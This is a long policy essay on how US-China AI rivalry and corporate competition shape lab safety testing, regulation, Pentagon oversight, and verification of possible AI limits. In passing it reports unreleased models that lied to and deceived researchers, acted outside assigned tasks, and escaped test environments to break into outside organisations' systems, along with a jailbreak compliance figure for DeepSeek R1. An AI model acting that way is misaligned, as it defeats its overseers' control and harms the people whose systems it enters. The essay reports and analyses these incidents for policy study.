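OpenAI gave testers about six months with GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. By April 2025 it was giving them days, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one tester from the same report: "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

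A shorter testing period need not mean proportionally less testing. OpenAI says in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it now improves its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and has built automated tests to keep up. A small update needs less checking than a new model, and software can ask a model thousands of questions overnight. But automated tests check for dangers that somebody has already thought of, and people need time with a model to find new ones.

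The press accounts mainly blame competition between companies. City AM names Google, Meta and xAI as the competitors OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of. Only TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025), from a minor technology site, adds DeepSeek. The rush in testing also began before DeepSeek alarmed Washington. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to keep its May launch date. The launch came one day before Google's annual developer conference.

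### Promises that depend on competitors

Since 2023 the leading labs have published policies that tie their safeguards to what their models can do. For example, if a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the lab would have to add protections before releasing it.

On 15 April 2025, four days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI announced that it may relax its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer.

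These conditions are easiest to meet when the competitor is most careless. Once someone has released a dangerous model with no safeguards, a second model with weak safeguards adds little to the total risk and is still more protective than the first. The careless developer could be American or Chinese, but a Chinese open-weight model would be especially hard to deal with because American regulators have no power over the lab and nobody can recall the copies.

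Anthropic had made a stricter promise "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. The company still lists what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low, but it commits itself only to more modest measures that it expects to manage whatever others do. The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, praises Anthropic's honesty but thinks it is "basically giving up on hard commitments".

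One executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the strictest requirements were very hard for one company to meet. For instance, a lab would probably need help from national security agencies to stop the most capable foreign spies from stealing a model.

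The announcement does not mention China. In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic warns that if one lab paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this has not happened yet. Anthropic therefore gave up its promise because it expected this pressure, before any competitor had tested that promise.

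Part of the promise survives, with conditions. If a model could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or greatly speed up AI progress, Anthropic will delay it until it can make a strong case for the model's safety, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model too. This applies the idea that a lead gives a developer time for safety. A national lead may not be enough, however, because an American lab a month behind would release Anthropic from this promise just as a Chinese lab would. Anthropic also promises that if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case for its safety, it will delay its own model until its precautions are at least as good as theirs, as far as it can judge. It says it may pause in other circumstances but has not committed to doing so.

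The company had already loosened some smaller rules. In October 2024 it lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval made its teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. In May 2025, the same month it first brought its current security standard into force, it decided that the standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, such as an employee working for a foreign government.

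But the policy also made Anthropic build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and the 2026 version requires regular public reports on the risks of the company's models. Fear of foreign governments can also improve safety by encouraging developers to secure their models against theft. Anthropic recommends that developers of the most advanced models protect them against well-funded state attackers. A thief could run a stolen model without its developer's filters or monitoring, so better security protects the public as well as the developer's lead.

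### When labs held back

OpenAI twice chose to slow down somewhat in the late summer of 2026. In August, one of its unreleased models got into outside computer systems during an internal test of its hacking skills. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company tightened its controls and began rewriting its safety rules. OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

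On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned to launch it in October. In tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

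OpenAI probably gave something up by holding the model back, because it had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. But the company had released GPT-6 Astra and two smaller models that month, so it still had new products to sell, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Customers would also have noticed a model that ignored their instructions. The case is good evidence that OpenAI will hold back a model with obvious faults, but weaker evidence that it would do so over dangers users would not see.

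Both decisions also came after things had gone wrong. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed a testing incident. NASA and the Soviet space programme had likewise slowed down after fatal accidents, so a pause after an accident does not show that there was enough caution before it.

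Outside evaluators have gained more access to the labs. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by the non-profit evaluator METR, examines whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their developers' control. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees much the same access as its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

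METR has published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October. It has also investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Such work gives outsiders a view of systems the public cannot yet use, as Fudenberg and Koh recommend. Evaluators like METR can warn people about a model but cannot stop a lab from releasing it.

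### China as an argument against regulation

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. His AI adviser David Sacks cited R1 as proof that Trump was right to revoke the order, which Sacks said had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

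The Republican Party promised the repeal in its July 2024 platform, before R1 was released, so R1 cannot have been the reason for it. The party objected that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Rivalry was clearer in the replacement order, which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

Industry had been using the argument for years. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make American firms fall behind Chinese ones. *AI Arms Race 2.0*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, finds the same argument in campaigns against a federal privacy law, a set of 2022 antitrust bills and an AI accountability bill. The AI Now Institute (2025) also wrote, in a document in a congressional hearing record, that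 industry interests were "cynically" promoting the race as an argument against antitrust enforcement.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* has more recent examples. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required companies to safety-test powerful models before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and tied it to every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. A lobbying group funded by Meta ran ads about the race and warned against a "patchwork" of state laws.

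Transformer also has a point of view, since its main funder supports work on catastrophic risks from AI. Its examples show that companies often used the China argument where it suited them, but not how often the argument changed a legislator's vote. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but his stated objection was that the bill applied to models based on their size and cost, whether or not people used them for anything risky.

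Attempts to override state AI laws are a better test of the argument, which has had mixed success. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Supporters said that fifty sets of rules would help China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Trump tried again in December with an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. In the order, he described a race with adversaries and said American companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win it. But a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, and California and New York have both passed laws requiring large developers to publish safety plans. In May 2026 OpenAI published an explanation of how it complies with California's law and with European Union rules.

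Many people who make the China argument believe it. The investor Marc Andreessen calls Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". In a post that Transformer quotes, Bessent similarly argued that AI would be less safe if any other country set "the global standard". American rules bind only developers who operate in the United States. If those rules slowed developers enough for China to take the lead, the most powerful systems could belong to a government that already uses AI to control its citizens, and American law could not make those systems safe.

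This objection is serious when applied to a rule that would delay American labs by many months, but weak when applied to the 2023 order, under which a lab could report its tests without delaying a release. The objection also depends on what China is trying to do. Transformer points out that China's main AI plan, AI+, never mentions AGI and focuses on using AI in industry. Several Chinese companies do want to build AGI, but they have far less money. People can also fear China without opposing regulation. Anthropic, for example, wants both tighter controls on chips for China and regulation of AI by Congress.

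### Speed at the Pentagon

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth sent military leaders a new AI strategy. In it, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, says military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". In the same memo, Hegseth called slowness a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" but did not define alignment. Readers usually take it to mean the alignment of AI systems, but it could also mean agreement between the department's offices.

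In his memo, Hegseth says he wants the armed forces to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He tells officials to remove "blockers" in several areas, including "test and evaluation and certification". A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that Congress has not written into law. Officials must report each month how quickly they are putting the main AI projects into use, but the memo does not require monthly figures on errors or accidents.

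New Pentagon contracts must also allow "any lawful use" of a company's AI, so a lab could not forbid a legal military use in the contract even if it thought its model was too unreliable for it. The Pentagon would then decide how much risk to accept, instead of the company.

The memo refers to "adversaries" but never names China. It also describes the race as "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation", so competition between companies matters too, because it produces new models for the Pentagon to adopt. But no company is competing with the Pentagon to field weapons, so the Pentagon's reason for hurrying has to be another country's armed forces, or an official's belief about them.

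Hegseth ordered cuts to Operational Test and Evaluation, the office that checks whether new weapons work, in May 2025, more than seven months before the AI strategy. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, shows that the office went from 89 civilian posts to 30 within about a month and had 45 by January 2026. It oversaw 265 weapons programmes in 2024 and 173 in 2025, though the staff cuts were one of several reasons for that fall.

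GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The oversight gap is widest for weapons the Pentagon wants quickly. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February the office was overseeing just 15 of about 110 fast-track programmes. Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them. Troops could now receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

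Outsiders have also lost a way to check which major weapons are safe and effective. By August 2026 the testing office had taken all its public reports off its website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes a letter of protest from two Democrats in Congress, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross.

Hegseth gave efficiency and speed as his reasons. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* quotes his order, which called some of the office's work "redundant" and said it did not support agility. The cuts may also have had another motive. In *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*, Albon (2025) cites sources who said the office's plan to oversee testing of Golden Dome, Trump's proposed missile shield, had helped provoke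 them. Officials may complain about slow testing when they want to protect a favourite project from criticism.

The weapons office examines ships, aircraft and missiles as well as software, and GAO's totals do not separate the programmes that use AI. The figures are therefore evidence of a general loss of oversight just before the Pentagon sped up its adoption of AI, but not of any AI weapon failing as a result. The absence of known failures in peacetime is not very reassuring, because the US Navy discovered its torpedo's faults only in battle.

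### An accord without penalties

On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump now prefers for AI of any kind.) They agreed that companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

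- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
- A separate team inside the company checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company checks the controls too.
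- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole arrangement and receives the auditors' reports.

Most of this resembles how banks and other large companies manage financial risk. It could prevent the kind of failure that the New York Times described at OpenAI, because a warning that executives dismiss could still reach the board by another route. It could also put pressure on a company that has given outsiders less access than its competitors have.

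But the auditors check whether a company's controls work as the company intended, so a lab that sets itself a low standard could pass. The accord creates no legal requirements, so companies face no legal penalties for ignoring it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord also sets no limit on the speed of development, and in Gan's model the race continues when audits come without such a limit. OpenAI says it supports international standards for when development should slow or stop, but the accord contains none.

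The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text allows for later laws, so both readings are possible. Amazon, which released Ergo two months later, was not among the signatories.

A series of accidents at American labs was the immediate cause of the accord. Rivalry with China may help explain why the accord is so mild, since Trump wants American dominance in AI and has resisted new safety rules. But he generally dislikes regulating business, so he might have preferred a voluntary agreement anyway.

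### Chinese rules and Chinese labs

China was in some ways stricter than the US under Biden, although Sacks complained that Biden had regulated American labs without asking whether China would do the same. Since August 2023, Chinese companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering a chatbot to the public. Under official guidance from 2024, they should prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a random sample.

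Many of those questions test whether a model says things that the Chinese government forbids. A company can spend weeks on such tests without learning whether its model could help someone make a weapon or escape human control. Still, regulators who can keep a chatbot off the market can also demand other tests if they decide those tests matter. *China's AI Policies* (2026), a draft survey of the rules up to May 2026, describes China's central government as more active than Washington in coordinating its AI companies.

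Chinese officials showed more concern about these larger dangers in November 2026. On November 3, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering an AI system's whole life cycle, the news site ifeng reported. Later that month, an essay on global AI governance in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

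Labs do not have to follow an essay, and the value of the promised standards will depend on which models they cover and what happens to those that fail. But fear of falling behind the United States has not stopped the Party from discussing catastrophe in public, though it may have made the discussion harder. Samm Sacks, an American expert on Chinese technology policy, attended a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, as the White House published its plan to win the AI race. One Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made things harder for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

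Chinese labs have generally published less about safety testing than American ones, and some of their models have had weak safeguards. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, reported that an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and has a political interest in making Chinese models look bad, but bias alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

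Labs in both China and the United States have received low grades for safety. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute graded eight labs on their safety practices. The Chinese labs DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu received grades in the D range, but so did the American labs xAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI, also American, did best, with a C+ each. The grades relied heavily on what the labs disclosed, so a lab that tested carefully but published nothing would score badly.

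Rivalry with the United States is only one possible reason for weaker safeguards in China. Chinese labs have less money and fewer chips for testing, partly because of American export controls. They also compete fiercely with one another, and their regulators have asked mainly about forbidden speech. The labs often release their models' weights openly, which makes the weaker safeguards more serious because users can remove whatever protections a lab has added.

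### How much of this comes from the rivalry between states?

Competition between American companies and the labs' own accidents explain the labs' behaviour better than fear of China does. If fear of China had made them hurry, they should have cut their testing after R1 appeared and found it harder to hold back as Chinese models improved. But OpenAI rushed its tests of GPT-4o eight months before R1, when its main worry was Google, and it paused training and shelved a model in August and September 2026, shortly after Moonshot released Kimi K3.

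The rivalry has probably influenced the labs more through its effect on regulation. A government can keep its companies from cutting safety to compete by making them all meet the same standard. The US government has not done so. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic cited the lack of effective regulation, along with "heightened competition", when it explained the end of its pause promise. To the extent that fear of China kept Congress from acting, the rivalry left the companies to compete without a shared minimum safety standard.

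It is hard to say how large that effect is. Congress has also failed for decades to pass a general privacy law, including in years when few Americans worried about Chinese technology. Corporate lobbying, distrust of regulation and disagreement between the parties would have made a strong AI law hard to pass anyway. It would therefore be premature to blame China for most of the missing legislation, even though politicians and companies often mention it.

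Rivalry between states has lowered the official standard of caution most at the Pentagon. Hegseth justified his tolerance for risk by saying the United States was in a military race, and he told officials to treat testing rules as obstacles. Even there, the cuts to the testing office may have had other motives, and the public cannot see how much testing individual AI systems still receive.

If OpenAI used its exception to relax its safeguards because of a Chinese model, that would be a clear sign of pressure from China on the labs. OpenAI has promised to tell the public if it relaxes them for such a reason.

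## Can rivals check each other's restraint?

Roussel and colleagues found that over a wide range of dangers, two countries will both pause if each trusts the other to pause. But neither government is likely to rely on trust alone for its security. Each will want to know whether the other has slowed down, and early enough to speed up again if it hasn't.

Verification does not have to catch every breach. When the US Senate considered a missile treaty in 1988, the negotiator Paul Nitze argued that the United States had to be able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the Soviet Union the benefit. By that standard, how much checking a country needs depends on how much a rival could gain by cheating, and how quickly.

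### When inspection reveals too much

Rivals could often save money by agreeing to have fewer weapons, but they rarely make such agreements. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, blame a conflict between transparency and security. An inspection open enough to prove that a country is keeping an agreement may also show the inspector how to attack that country.

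Suppose two countries are considering a deal that limits each to 100 missiles on lorries that hide in forests. An inspector who can find every lorry can confirm the number, but the inspector's air force could then destroy them all in a morning. An inspector who sees only ten lorries chosen by the host creates no such danger but can't confirm the total. The two countries can make a deal only if some level of access in between would reveal cheating without leaving the host's missiles open to attack.

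Iraq complained throughout the 1990s that United Nations weapons inspectors were spying on it. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. Iraq had also hidden weapons programmes from the inspectors, so both sides had reason for suspicion.

AI makes this conflict worse in one respect, because an engineer who reads how a rival lab trains its models may be able to use the method the following week, whereas an inspector cannot build a missile just from seeing one.

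### How the Cold War treaties got round the problem

In 1958 scientists from the Western and Soviet blocs met in Geneva to work out how to police a ban on nuclear tests, and proposed a network of at least 160 monitoring stations on land. Tests in the air were easy to detect because they scatter radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far outside the country responsible. The United States had discovered the first Soviet atomic test this way in 1949. But a small underground explosion could be mistaken for an earthquake.

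The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. By early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year, and the Soviet Union, which regarded inspectors as spies, was offering two or three. That summer the negotiators dropped underground tests from the treaty and finished their work in less than two weeks. The Limited Test Ban Treaty covered the atmosphere, space and the sea, where each side could detect tests from afar. It spared people much fallout, but the arms race continued with underground tests, and both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

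Satellites made the next step possible because each government could use them to count the other's silos and submarines. In the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), signed in 1972, the two governments froze their numbers of missile launchers and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide launchers from them. But satellite photographs could not show how many warheads each missile carried. The agreements left warheads unlimited, and by the end of the decade each side had thousands more.

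The negotiators of the second SALT treaty, signed in 1979, partly solved the problem of verifying how many warheads the other side's missiles carried. They agreed that if either side had ever tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type would count as carrying several, whatever was really on it. This let each side apply the rule by observing the other's flight tests from outside, without having to inspect individual missiles.

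Satellites could expose a violation but not end it. In 1983 American analysts spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, where a 1972 treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space and admitted only in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty.

Inspectors finally got inside military sites under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 had destroyed 2,692. Inspectors counted the missiles at their bases, watched crews destroy them and returned at short notice to look for more. American inspectors also kept a permanent post at the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors had one outside a factory in Utah. They could measure and sometimes scan large containers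 that came out, but could not move freely inside the factories.

The treaty was easier to verify because it abolished the whole class of missile. Finding a single banned missile was enough to show a violation, and secrets about weapons due for destruction were worth less. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was also far more willing than earlier leaders to admit foreigners. Washington had been demanding inspections anywhere and at any time. When the Soviet Union accepted the idea in 1987, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors could ask to enter American intelligence sites and private factories, so the Americans retreated to a narrower scheme.

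The permanent posts closed in 2001, when the inspection period ended. In 2019 the United States left the treaty after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile.

### The treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. A weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory, and a small stock of bacteria can grow into a large one within days, so negotiators had nothing they could count the way they could count missile silos.

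The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme. From the mid-1970s much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and came to employ tens of thousands of people. Its scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox during a period when Soviet doctors were helping to eradicate smallpox.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak but could not inspect the site, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible.

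Scientists established what had happened only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) mapped where the victims had been in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory, and farm animals had died further along the same line. The wind had blown in that direction shortly before the outbreak.

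The lack of inspections also harmed the United States, which kept its word but gained little reassurance from the treaty. Its restraint did not reassure the Soviet Union either. President Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, recalled that Soviet scientists assumed the Americans were lying.

Governments tried for years to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories and still miss a determined cheat. Coe and Vaynman describe this conflict between detecting cheating and protecting secrets. It may have no good solution for biological weapons.

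### What could an AI inspector count?

Some parts of AI development are, like missile silos, hard to hide. A few factories, most of them in Taiwan, make nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A large data centre needs as much electricity as a city and a lot of cooling, and satellites can see the equipment that supplies both. The largest training runs use tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months.

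Other parts of AI are small and easy to hide, like a vial of anthrax. A new training method may be a few pages of mathematics, and a finished model is a file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

| What an agreement might limit | How an outsider could check | How ready the method is | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
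| Size of data centres | Satellite pictures, heat, power supply | Usable now | What the computers are doing |
| Number of advanced chips | Factory and sales records, counts on site | Possible with existing inspection methods | Smuggled chips and undeclared factories |
| Size of training runs | Logs, network monitors, repeating part of the calculation | Mostly research | Runs on undeclared chips |
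| Training methods | Interviews, whistleblowers, spying | Unreliable | Almost anything a small, loyal team keeps quiet |
| Copies of models | No good method | None | Nearly everything |

The third row matters most because an agreement to slow frontier AI development is mainly about how people use their chips. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions. The two have become harder to tell apart even from inside, because in reinforcement learning a model trains by producing huge numbers of answers and learning from the good ones.

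Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check without watching everything. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training. The developer would explain how it had produced that model, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the calculation to see whether they got the same result. To look for secret runs, they would examine chips at random. If a cheat is using a fraction *f* of the declared chips, the chance of catching at least one of them in a sample of *n* is:

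1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a secret run uses 5 percent of the chips, inspectors who sample 60 chips have about a 95 percent chance of finding it. If it uses 1 percent, they need to sample about 300 for the same chance. Both samples are small for a site with 100,000 chips. But the method assumes that cheats cannot tamper with the records, and it does not cover undeclared chips.

Repeating a lab's calculations could also reveal its methods. One proposal is to run them in a sealed facility that both governments build and guard together, on computers that report only whether the result matched.

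*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford University report, concludes that states could eventually check several kinds of AI agreement without giving away too much, provided that they first invest in the technology. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches: security features built into the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three that rely on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. A cheat would have to defeat all six. The paper also warns that many of the devices do not exist yet or have not faced a serious attack.

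That warning is justified. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could steal secret keys from its processor and forge the reports meant to prove what the server is running. A government trying to cheat would own the servers and could spend much more.

### How long would a limit on chips hold?

Better training methods gradually weaken any limit on computing power. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months.

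Suppose a frontier model takes 100,000 chips 100 days to train, or 10 million chip-days, and two countries agree to build nothing more capable. One of them hides 5,000 chips. Starting at once, it would need 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to train a forbidden model. If it waits two years, training methods improve eightfold and the same model takes 1.25 million chip-days:

1,250,000 ÷ 5,000 = 250 days

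The hidden chips, nearly useless when the agreement begins, could therefore produce a forbidden model in under three years. In Nitze's terms, the time to detect the violation and respond keeps shrinking. The two countries would have to regularly lower the limit or also slow research into training methods, which is much harder to check.

China would need better inspections of American chips than the United States would need of Chinese ones, because by Kahl's figures American firms have about seven times as much AI computing power as Chinese firms. If the United States hid a tenth of its chips, they would equal about 70 percent of China's total computing power, whereas the United States could easily catch up after discovering that China had secretly used a tenth of its own. China therefore has more to fear from a small amount of cheating by the other side, although American politicians usually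 ask how they could trust China to keep an agreement.

Export controls make China's chips harder to count. They encourage smuggling and give China a reason to build its own chip industry, whose output American officials cannot check against Taiwanese records. Beijing also has a good reason to refuse a full count, because Washington would learn from it how well the controls were working and where the gaps were.

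### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi held the first of their 2026 summits in Beijing in May, which led to a Board of Trade to negotiate tariff cuts. AI formally became part of the trade talks on 20 September, when Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry calling this the first dialogue on AI under the trade talks. US and Chinese officials had also met about AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden.

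Bessent said afterwards that the two sides had agreed to an emergency line for AI incidents. He told CNBC that he wanted a shared understanding of the main dangers, including AI agents that escape control and non-state groups that use AI for hacking, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. He also said that OpenAI's managers were responsible for the Hugging Face incident and that labs could slow their research whenever they liked.

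Xi came to the White House on 24 September and said AI must develop under human control. The next day the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). But Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A few days later, around the time he announced the voluntary accord with six American companies, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*).

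The dialogue survived, and on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also said the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Six days later the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls again and extended them to Chinese companies that rent computing power in other countries.

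The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Their governments have described the results differently:

- Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
- Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds that Bessent called this one of the main achievements of the trip.
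- The Chinese state news agency's account, Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, has Xi calling for AI to stay under human control and Trump calling for more cooperation on it. It does not mention an agreement about military decisions.

Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work. The understanding goes further than the one Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it would be very difficult to verify. An inspector could examine a drone and find a button for a human operator, but its owner could remove that step with a software update an hour later.

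It is unclear whether officials held a separate round of the dialogue in November. In a Caixin opinion article published on 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the round as scheduled for that month, and by early December neither government had announced a result. Abiri thinks the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

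The incident channel is the most concrete product of these talks, but it remains vague. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the governments have not said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The channel also provides no verification, since each side decides what to tell the other.

A quick call between Washington and Beijing could prevent a disaster. If an American lab's AI agent escaped and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. US officials could call to explain the intrusion and help Chinese engineers stop it, but only if Chinese officials answered and believed them. In February 2023, after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, the Pentagon asked for a call between defence chiefs and China declined.

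### Limits proposed by the labs

American researchers and executives have asked for more than their government has negotiated. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI voiced support for Amodei's September call to slow frontier AI development. Fudenberg and Koh describe an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies from competition.

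The letter's request does not require either country to slow down yet. Governments could build and test monitoring equipment now and decide later whether to use it. Hidden progress makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so by that reasoning the equipment would also make a later agreement easier to sustain.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the limits would rise over time, but a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

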